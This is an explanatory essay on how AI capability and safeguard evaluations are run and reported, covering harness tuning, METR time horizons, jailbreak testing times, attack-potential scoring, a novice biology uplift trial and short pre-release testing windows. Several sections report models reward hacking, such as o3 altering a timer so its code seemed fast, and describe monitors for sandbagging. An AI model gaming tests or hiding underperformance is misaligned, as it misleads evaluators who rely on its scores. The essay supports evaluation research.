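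The 10-point gain would be more informative if AISI had reported the number of people involved as well as the calendar time. Two weeks might mean 80 person-hours or several hundred. AISI also reports the score only before and after the work. A curve of score against hours, like its curves of score against tokens, would suggest whether a third week would have helped.

It is also unclear which tasks the team used to measure the gain. The main text says they were the development tasks, but the caption says the team developed the harness on a separate set. If the team tuned and tested the harness on the same tasks, some of the gain comes from fitting the harness to those tasks and would not carry over to others. If the caption is right, the reported gain is a fair estimate for this model at this budget.

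A reader cannot simply add 10 points to every security score from a lightly developed harness. But AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, partly because it does not always do this kind of harness work.

### How reading transcripts changed METR's estimates

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the labour behind each of its estimates. METR runs the agent six times on every task, for about 1,000 runs in total. Staff, language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve reward hacking, and several reviewers check the flagged runs and decide their scores. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

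METR added GPT-5.4 to its published estimates on 10 April 2026. According to OpenAI, the model's time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 when human reviewers examined the same runs and excluded reward hacking.

A few corrected runs can have such a large effect because of how METR calculates the horizon. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of a task, then finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For a strong model, the crossing point depends mostly on the longest tasks. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 runs are on tasks of 8 to 16 hours, and that the agent succeeds in 33 of them, or 55%. The crossing point is then probably in that range or above it. If reviewers find that 12 of the 33 successes involved cheating and rescore them as failures, they change only 1.2% of all the scores, but the success rate on these tasks drops to 35% and the crossing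 point moves towards shorter tasks.

Reading transcripts can raise an estimate too. Reviewers may find that a task lacked a necessary file, or that a run stopped because it ran out of tokens. METR checks for insufficient token budgets and reward hacking at the same stage.

Even careful review may not settle the result, because a run in which the model cheated does not show whether it could have done the task honestly. METR normally counts cheating as failure. In June, METR (2026) reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol under this rule and two alternatives. The model had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested in the same type of harness.

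| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data on several long tasks that would have been informative. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones. Reviewers might have caught more cheating with more hours, but the extra time could not have helped them decide which of the three rules was right. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that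 judgement.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol are no longer among the newest models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest assessment of public models, was published in November. The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Software can do some of the reading. AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests to look for models that reasoned about deliberately underperforming, and found none. If the transcripts were independent, the rule of three would put the share containing reasoning the monitor can recognise below about 0.11%. But the monitor may miss some cases. When AISI instructed models to underperform, its monitors became less accurate as the tasks grew harder, partly because deliberate failures looked like ordinary mistakes.

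### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI also tests safeguards by looking for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across a range of harmful requests. It has found one in every system it has tested. A report that said only whether the testers succeeded would therefore give every system the same result. The time they needed can distinguish a system that anyone might break from one that takes a specialist most of a day.

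The Trends Report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological-misuse requests on the first and more than 7 hours on the second. The two attacks performed about equally well. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. It also cautions that getting a model to comply does not by itself establish the risk, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

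*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's press release for the report, describes the change as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That description is too general, because AISI does not name the two systems or say that one replaced the other. AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that safeguards had improved much less outside biological misuse and on open-weight models.

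A single measured time for each system is also too little data to support a figure as exact as 40. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work, one success after 7 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average time of about 2 to 280 hours. One success after 10 minutes is compatible with an average of about 3 minutes to 6.6 hours.

Under the same assumption, if two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the second takes at least r times as long as the first is 1/(1 + r). For a 42-fold difference, that is 1 in 43. The two times are therefore fairly good evidence that the second system was harder to break, but the true ratio between their average times could be barely above 1 or more than 1,600. AISI's description of the attacks is more persuasive than the ratio, because the attack on the first system used a weakness that was already public, while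 the second system required a new attack.

### What "no bypass found in N hours" supports

Sometimes testers run out of time before they find anything. If the chance of success is again constant and the average time to find a bypass is T hours, the probability of finding none in N hours is e^(−N/T). Setting this to 0.05 gives T ≈ N/3. So if testers find no bypass in 30 hours, we can say with 95% confidence that testers like them would need at least 10 hours on average.

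An average of 10 hours to find a universal jailbreak offers limited reassurance, because an attacker as skilled as the testers would have nearly a 10% chance of succeeding in the first hour. If a hundred such attackers each worked independently for an hour, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Because a universal jailbreak is reusable, that one success may be enough for all of them.

The assumption that the chance of success stays constant is doubtful. Testers may spend the first hours on known attacks, which work quickly or not at all. After that, they may learn from their failures and become more likely to succeed, or they may run out of ideas. Thirty hours without a successful attack are therefore weak evidence about the next thirty.

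Another reason one team's time is a weak estimate is that hours worked by the same people are not independent. Suppose that half of all expert teams know a line of attack that takes an hour on average, and that the other half would never think of it. A single team has about a 50% chance of failing for 30 hours, because it may belong to the second half. If ten independently chosen teams work for 3 hours each, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.2%. The second test is much better at detecting this weakness, although both total 30 hours. It would be worse at detecting a weakness that takes any team 20 hours of continuous work to find. A report should therefore state how many teams worked and how long each one spent, as well as the total hours.

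The time needed to jailbreak a model can also depend on the type of request. AISI found that the same model could take much longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. A tester who spent thirty hours without finding a biological bypass would therefore learn little about how well the model resists requests for help with computer crime.

### Why hours are not comparable

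Hours are not a uniform unit of effort. An expert gets further in an hour than a novice does, and someone who knows how the safeguards work gets further than someone who has to guess. In AISI's comparison, the 10 minutes cover the time its expert took to find and apply a public weakness, but not the time someone else had spent discovering it. The 7 hours include developing a new attack. Part of the 40-fold difference therefore depends on whose work was counted.

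Tools also change how much testers can do in an hour. OpenAI reports that AISI's testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software for their attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards. Testers with such an agent can do in an afternoon what might otherwise take days. A number of hours that meant substantial effort in 2024 may mean much less now.

This objection holds for bare totals of hours, including the tester hours that some developers state in their system cards. A reader who sees 20 hours in one report and 40 in another cannot conclude that the second test was more thorough. But this is a reason to report who did the testing and what they had to work with alongside the hours, not to leave the hours out. Evaluators of conventional IT products already have a way to report these details.

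### The Common Criteria "attack potential" score

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Evaluators follow a shared handbook, *CEM:2022* (2022), whose method includes an attack potential score that measures the effort an attack requires. *Addendum to CEM*, from EURO-MILS, a European research project on secure computer systems, lists the score's five factors as elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. The evaluator gives points for each factor and adds them up, with a higher total meaning a more demanding attack.

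The factors apply easily to AI safeguards. Knowledge of the target could include how the developer's filters work. The window of opportunity could be the time an attacker has before the developer notices and closes the account. Equipment could include computing power and custom attack software.

Attackers break the safeguards of three hypothetical AI systems, each after four days of work with unlimited access and ordinary equipment. A novice using only public information breaks the first. A team of experts with the same information breaks the second, and a team of experts who also have the developer's most closely guarded design documents breaks the third. The points below come from O'Donoghue (2026), *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, a presentation to an industry body that sets standards for secure devices.

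| Factor | Points across the scale | System 1: novice | System 2: experts | System 3: experts with secret documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (under a week) to 19 (over six months) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (multiple experts) | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) to 11 (critical) | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
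| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (multiple bespoke items) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1** | **9** | **20** |

The scores show that the first system offers almost no protection, while an attacker needs both specialist skill and inside information to break the third. A report that gave only the four days would make all three systems look equally secure.

The score also links a test to a threat actor. Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, explains that developers state the attack potential of the attackers they expect, and evaluators assess whether the product resists attackers at that level. An AI developer could likewise state which level of attacker its safeguards should withstand and show that the testers had at least that much skill, knowledge, access and equipment, instead of reporting that they found no bypass in 30 hours.

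### What the score leaves out

The time scale is too coarse for current AI safeguards, since AISI's 10-minute and 7-hour attacks would both fall in the "under a week" class and receive the same points for time. But the Common Criteria handbook is deliberately generic, and EURO-MILS notes that particular fields, such as smartcards, set their own values. The smartcard version is in current use in Europe, where the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published an edition titled *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025). A version for AI would need to distinguish minutes from hours and hours from days. It would also need to account for the token budget, which the five factors include only if evaluators treat it as equipment.

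The total score can hide what kind of attacker could succeed. A novice who tried for eight months with public information and ordinary equipment would score 19, almost the same as the experts with secret documents in the example. A developer might stop the novice by closing suspicious accounts and the experts by guarding its documents, so it needs the score for each factor as well as the total.

The total also does not show how much easier an attack becomes after the first success. The smartcard version partly addresses this by scoring the work of finding an attack separately from the work of carrying it out. But evaluators then add the two scores, because both phases make up the complete attack (Joint Interpretation Library, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices*, 2020). Once somebody posts a jailbreak online, later attackers only have to carry it out, so the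 combined score, which describes the first attacker's effort, overstates theirs.

The score also does not measure how much harm an attack would do or how often it would work. O'Donoghue notes that the smartcard method gives little weight to risk analysis and does not really consider attacks with several parts. He adds that for connected devices, the catastrophic case is an attack that scales to many of them. The same concern applies to an AI service with millions of users, where an attack that takes little effort but yields a harmless answer may matter less than one that takes much effort to develop but that anyone can then repeat.

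The score is also easiest to apply to a successful attack, because the evaluator can see what it required. When testers find no bypass, they can score their own effort, but the easiest attack they missed may take far less effort. O'Donoghue's group is working on ratings for software, including a method for cases where evaluators cannot show that a weakness is exploitable. The group's slides list AI agents as a new topic under the time needed to find a weakness.

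## What a trial of 153 novices can and cannot rule out

To learn what people can do with a model's help, testers have to study people as well as the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology by comparing people who had AI with people who had only the internet. It found no significant difference in the main outcome, and it documents the testing effort in enough detail for readers to judge how informative this null result is.

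### Who took part and what they could use

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. Both groups could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions or message anyone.

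The AI group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and the researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial tested the models' capabilities rather than their safeguards. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

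The trial had 39 sessions of four hours each. The 153 participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours of laboratory time. They worked alone on five tasks that used low-risk materials and represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but the researchers told them only the goal of each task, not how to reach it. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from. Before the trial began, the team registered its main outcome, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

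### What the two groups achieved

In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group. The table shows this result and the success rates for individual tasks. A ratio above 1 favours the AI group.

| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
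|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** | **0.79** | **0.24 to 2.62** |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

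The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells was the closest to significance. The AI group succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average, and among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, its advantage was significant, with 80% succeeding compared with 63% in the other group. Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several outcomes, so an isolated significant result is more likely to be due to chance.

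They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step. These 21 results are far from independent evidence. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead.

### Statistical power

Even if AI doubled the success rate, 77 people might by chance include few who finish. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will give a significant result if the true effect has a stated size. It corresponds to q in the formula for null results. Power rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect. It tends to be lower when almost everyone fails, because there are few successes to compare.

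Based on pilot work, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At those rates, 75 people per group would have produced about 14 successes against 30, with a 90% chance of a significant result. They recruited enough people, but the tasks were much harder for novices than expected, so the main comparison included only nine successes.

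After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its statistical power using the success rate observed in the internet group. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, that chance would have been about 73%.

The AI group would have needed 13 successes, compared with five in the internet group, for a significant result under the test the researchers used. Ten successes, twice as many as in the internet group, would still have led to a main finding of "no significant difference".

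### "No significant difference" and "no difference"

The P value of 0.759 is the probability that the AI group would do at least this well, compared with the internet group, if AI made no difference. It is not a 76% probability that AI has no effect. It therefore doesn't confirm what a reader might conclude from the headline, that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory or even hinders them.

The confidence interval is more useful because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. The 21.6-point gain that the researchers planned for is therefore very unlikely, and so is the 15-point gain that outsiders expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record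 of accurate predictions) to predict the result. The median forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group.

The result rules out much less when expressed as a ratio. The researchers planned for success to become about 2.1 times as common with AI, and the median forecasts imply about 2.3 times. Both figures lie inside the interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Novices without AI succeeded so rarely that even doubling their success rate would have added fewer than seven percentage points.

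To rule out a difference that matters, researchers have to say how large a difference would matter and show that the whole interval falls below that size. This trial would support a finding of "no material help" if a safety policy allowed any gain below ten percentage points, but it would leave the question open if the policy's threshold were a doubling of the success rate.

Developers can miss this distinction in their own reports. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either Reflection's Beam or another model, Kimi K3. The report mentions the small sample and a significant outlier, then says "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices, where uplift means the extra ability a model gives its user. But these limitations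 call for a weaker conclusion, because they may explain why the trial could not tell the two models apart and are not evidence that both are harmless.

### What more participants would have settled

A larger trial would have narrowed the interval. At the researchers' original standard of 90% power, detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate would take roughly 350 people per group, and detecting a 40% relative increase would take about 1,800 per group. An earlier laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had 10 participants, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory.

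Researchers can also get more information from the participants they have. The interval for growing cells is much narrower than the one for the main outcome, with the same number of participants, because more than half of them succeeded at that task. Hong and colleagues made use of this by combining all five tasks in a statistical model, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. The combined result leans slightly in AI's favour, unlike the raw result, which leans slightly against it. The combined analysis uses more of the data, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that results on one task are informative about the others.

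More participants would have required more organisation as well as more money. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year. He considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than cost, since most of the costs are fixed.

### What more participants would not have changed

Even with ten thousand participants, the trial would have measured only how much mid-2025 models help. According to METR, four frontier models came out while it was running. The models the AI group used for most of the summer are now about a year and a half old. Medical trials have the same problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication.

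The age of the models matters here because their mistakes seem to have held participants back. In November, researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND went back to the participants' chats and notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They looked at the DNA task, which begins with a choice of materials that needs no laboratory skill. In the original records, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 finished the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

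Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. Their criticism changes the explanation of the null result but not the result itself. It also fits the original paper, in which Hong and colleagues noted that the models often recommended the wrong materials. The 41% is an upper estimate, though, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, and some of the others would have failed even with perfect advice.

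A larger sample of similar novices would not have been any better at using AI. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what went wrong with an experiment. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. According to METR, such a trial measures the model's ability and the user's skill together, so it may underestimate what more practised users could do. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, but this is weak evidence that practice wouldn't help, because people who are struggling may ask for more help.

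Strong performance at a computer does not carry over directly to the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%, and the interval for that effect excludes zero by a wide margin. This is compatible with the result of the 153-novice trial, because a person can get a correct answer from a model and still fail to apply it in the laboratory. A reader who saw only one of the studies would get a very different impression of the risk.

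The tasks also differed from a real attack. Active Site made the work easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying parts of the work and letting participants do the tasks separately. The virus they made was also simpler to produce than influenza. Other conditions made the work harder, since participants had eight weeks, could not study between sessions and could not ask anyone for advice. Nobody knows which set of differences matters more, and repeating the same design with more people would not answer that.

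The trial also covers only one kind of threat actor, novices. People with some training can ask better questions and recognise bad answers, so AI may become dangerous in their hands first. If so, a trial of novices would detect the danger late. The argument for studying novices is that there are vastly more of them, so even a small rise in their success rate could matter. Righetti accepts in the METR post that the trial directly addresses only one threat, and says that trials with experts will be substantially harder to run.

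### How the researchers and forecasters read the result

Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work but may have helped modestly. They warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Active Site has some confidence that the effect was not large, but says that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result of the main comparison.

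Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change is sensible because the trial result makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

Parry and colleagues also asked what would happen if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models. The median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the 2030 forecast is right and the internet group still succeeds about 6.6% of the time, a trial of the same size would probably again find no significant difference.

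## METR's short evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and o3

The trial with 153 novices took more than a year, and its models were old by the time the results came out. By contrast, evaluators who test a model before its release may have only a week or two with it. METR worked under such limits when it tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024 and o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. OpenAI has since replaced these models, but the cases are still useful because METR explained why its results might understate what the models could do and later measured o3 again.

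### The o1 models in 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and a later version of o1-preview on 3 September. METR finished on 9 September, so it had two weeks with the early version but only six days with the later one.

METR ran the models as agents on software and research tasks. In METR's basic harness, the models seemed to struggle to use tools and respond to feedback from their environment, and o1-preview did worse than models that were already public. But the o1 models were better than public models at planning, giving advice and writing code in a single step. METR therefore adapted the harness to these strengths by having the o1 models advise other models and having the agent choose among several options at each step. The resulting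 agents performed about as well as the best public model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did in METR's standard harness.

METR concluded that the models did not outperform the best public model it had evaluated, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A small amount of harness work had already raised performance substantially, and the models' reasoning and planning seemed strong. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and only a small proportion of o1-preview's appeared to reflect fundamental limits. When a few days of work bring a large gain and obvious faults remain, a few more days will probably bring another. The result was therefore a lower bound, like a score that is still rising when the tokens run out.

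The full o1 model followed in December with a second system card. *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) reports that METR tested an earlier checkpoint, a version saved during development, but gives no dates for METR's access. In the basic harness, the model again performed worse than a public model. After METR tailored the harness, partly by having the agent choose among six options at each step, o1 overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its overall performance was then about as good as that of people who had to stop after two hours on each task. This does not mean that o1 had a two-hour time horizon.

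Even then, METR estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. It did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and 42 of its 60 failures are spurious. If fixing the causes of these failures turned half of the 42 into successes, the success rate would rise to 61%. If it turned all of them into successes, the rate would be 82%, but this is an upper limit because some of the runs would still fail for real reasons. METR could have found out how much the fixes would raise the model's success rate only by making them and running the tasks again.

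### o3 and o4-mini in April 2025

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that METR evaluated earlier checkpoints of the two models over 15 days. OpenAI shared some of its internal results and helped METR interpret its own findings. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. Both were more capable than any other public model and exceeded METR's projections from past trends.

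In its report, published on 16 April, METR warned that it had done the evaluation in a relatively short time, with only simple harnesses, and that it expected more elicitation to raise performance. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, called both the testing time and the harness work inadequate. Even the quick test had shown that o3 was an advance, so the warning mattered more to readers who wanted to know how far the model was below some danger threshold.

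METR also found that o3 cheated in roughly 1% of its attempts. In one task, the agent has to make a computation on a graphics chip run faster. In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer so that its program seemed to take almost no time. METR scored these attempts as failures, as it normally does.

Seven weeks after the release, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gave a fuller account. The earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's main set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, METR eventually found cheating in every run. An overall rate of 1% could therefore lead a reader to trust the results on the research tasks too much.

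METR's staff found these cases largely by reading transcripts. On RE-Bench, they first looked for implausibly high scores. Where they found cheating, they read every run in that group of tasks and discovered many more cases, many of them failed attempts that hadn't produced a high score. Most HCAST tasks have no scores high enough to look suspicious, so another AI model screened the transcripts and staff checked the ones it flagged.

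METR compared the two screening methods, an AI monitor and a score check, on RE-Bench runs from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two cases of cheating, the monitor found two more, and the score check found one more, for a total of five. If the methods miss cases independently, the estimated true total is six (the monitor's four cases times the score check's three, divided by the two they share). The counts are small, and both methods might miss subtle cheating, so the true total could be higher. METR warned that it might have significantly underestimated the amount of cheating.

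A short evaluation can therefore produce a score that is too low, or one that is too high because of undetected cheating. METR expected o3's score to be too low, but a reader cannot assume this for every model.

### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply reduced the time for safety testing. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter, who said staff and outside groups recently had just days for their evaluations. A current tester called the reduction "reckless". According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023.

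METR's dated records support part of this account. In February 2025, METR received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 only a week before OpenAI released the model. But METR had 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, so the shortest periods did not apply to every evaluator. The comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate the change, if the six months covered the whole testing programme while the periods given in days covered individual testers.

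The Decoder reported OpenAI's reply. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI cited the efficiency of automated tests. A former technical employee had criticised testing checkpoints instead of final models, and OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

Automation saves time once a test works, but it would have helped less with METR's main difficulties. The harness did not suit o1, so an automated test using it would still have produced misleading scores, and somebody had to check o3's high scores for cheating.

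Evidence is mixed on whether results from an earlier checkpoint hold for the released version. METR saw similar cheating in the earlier and released versions of o3. But in OpenAI's own tests on hacking competition problems in September 2024, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of the high-school problems and 2.5% of the professional ones, while the final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. Neither solved any at college level. A developer that calls two versions "nearly identical" should therefore support the claim by repeating at least some of the tests on the version it releases.

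### What the days are for

Calendar time matters because each stage of an evaluation depends on the one before it. Evaluators first get the model working in their harness. They then run some tasks, read the failures, change the harness and run the tasks again. They cannot know what to fix until they have seen the first results.

Once the setup works, evaluators need repeated runs, because an agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR ran each model around eight times on each task for its estimates in this period. Many runs can proceed at once if the developer's service is fast enough. In September 2024, the o1-preview agent made some progress on two of seven AI research tasks, but problems with the speed of the service made METR's comparison with the best public model imprecise.

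Reviewers then read transcripts to find cheating, faulty tasks and runs that stopped for the wrong reason. Each problem they find may require rescoring or repeating a run, so METR's time-horizon process takes at least a week or two.

Evaluators also need time to interpret the results before the developer decides whether to release the model. They may want to ask the developer about a strange result, compare it with other tests or check whether a small change would reverse the conclusion. If they find a serious problem just before launch, the developer has to postpone or go ahead without understanding it. METR's work on o1-preview ended three days before the release, which left little time for a follow-up experiment.

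Suppose one round of runs takes a day, reading the transcripts takes another day, and repairing the harness takes half a day. Six days allow two rounds, with a day left over. Fifteen days allow four rounds and leave five days for final runs, review and discussion with the developer. Extra staff might cut the reading to half a day, so that six days would allow three rounds, but they would not shorten the runs themselves.

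Reports should give hours worked and days elapsed separately. Twenty people working for one eight-hour day put in 160 hours, and so does one person working full-time for four weeks. The team can read far more transcripts in a day but has almost no chance to learn from one round of testing and try another. The person working alone can go through many rounds but may lack expertise that someone on the team has.

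OpenAI's card does not give the number of hours METR worked during its 15 days with o3 and o4-mini. The number of days also needs explanation, because a count can include days off. METR's six days with the later version of o1-preview, for example, ran from a Tuesday to the following Monday and included a weekend. The count should start on the day the evaluators received the version whose results they report, since earlier work on another version may not carry over.

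### What later estimates changed

METR's original series of time-horizon estimates put o3 at 94 minutes, close to the hour and a half in the system card. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the estimate to 121 minutes. This 29% increase seems at first to confirm the warning that o3 could do better with more elicitation.

But METR had also enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, which AISI developed. METR tested o3 with each combination of tasks and software, so a reader can compare the effects of the two changes.

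| Set of tasks | o3's 50% time horizon with Vivaria | With Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Enlarged, 228 tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The enlarged task set raised METR's estimate with both the old and the new software. The new software lowered the estimate by 17% on the original tasks and barely changed it on the enlarged set. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs. On the original tasks, o3 scored significantly higher with the old software, Vivaria, apparently because its harness suited the model slightly better.

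The 2025 figure has held up reasonably well as a measurement of o3 in a simple harness. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 48 to 165 minutes and the new estimate's runs from 74 to 201, so each interval includes the other estimate. However, none of the four estimates shows what several more weeks of elicitation would have achieved, so they don't test METR's warning about o3.

METR's first results for o1 used a different scale, so there is no original time horizon to compare with a later one. Epoch AI notes that METR slightly modified its usual harness when it later estimated horizons for o1 and o1-preview. The best evidence that harness work mattered is that both models improved markedly in the short time available for the 2024 evaluations.

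OpenAI's own test results for o1-preview also rose after it updated its method. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that the final version of the model solved none of the college-level hacking problems. In December, it reported that o1-preview solved 25% of them. The rate on professional problems rose from 7.3% to 16%. OpenAI does not explain the update in enough detail to show whether better elicitation caused the rise. Still, a reader who took the September zero as a limit on the model's ability would have had to revise that view in December.

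Some errors take longer to find than any evaluation before release could allow. In its January revision, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring contained errors. Two months later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) described a statistical mistake. The calculation had penalized steep curves, which made METR's curves of success against task length flatter than the data warranted. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. A longer evaluation of o3 would have reduced the uncertainty about elicitation but left most of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

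### Evaluation periods in 2026

Short access periods have continued. AISI had four working days with the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, while the European benchmark is 20 business days. METR's time-horizon process would take longer than four days.

Testers can also get less done in a given number of days with newer models, because these models work on a task for longer. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. If each run took that long, and reading and repairs took the same time as in the schedule above, one round would take more than three days, and a 15-day evaluation would allow four rounds instead of six. AI tools may speed up reading and repairs, but they do not shorten the run.

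AISI's four days were enough because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. If every run had failed, the testers would have had time for perhaps one round of repairs before their access period ended.

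## How access to the model changes what a result supports

Developers decide how long an outside evaluation lasts and what testers may see and do, and both limit what a result can support.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels for outside testers, AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level combines access to the model, information about how the developer built and tested it, and time. Each also includes everything in the level before it. Testers get at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3.

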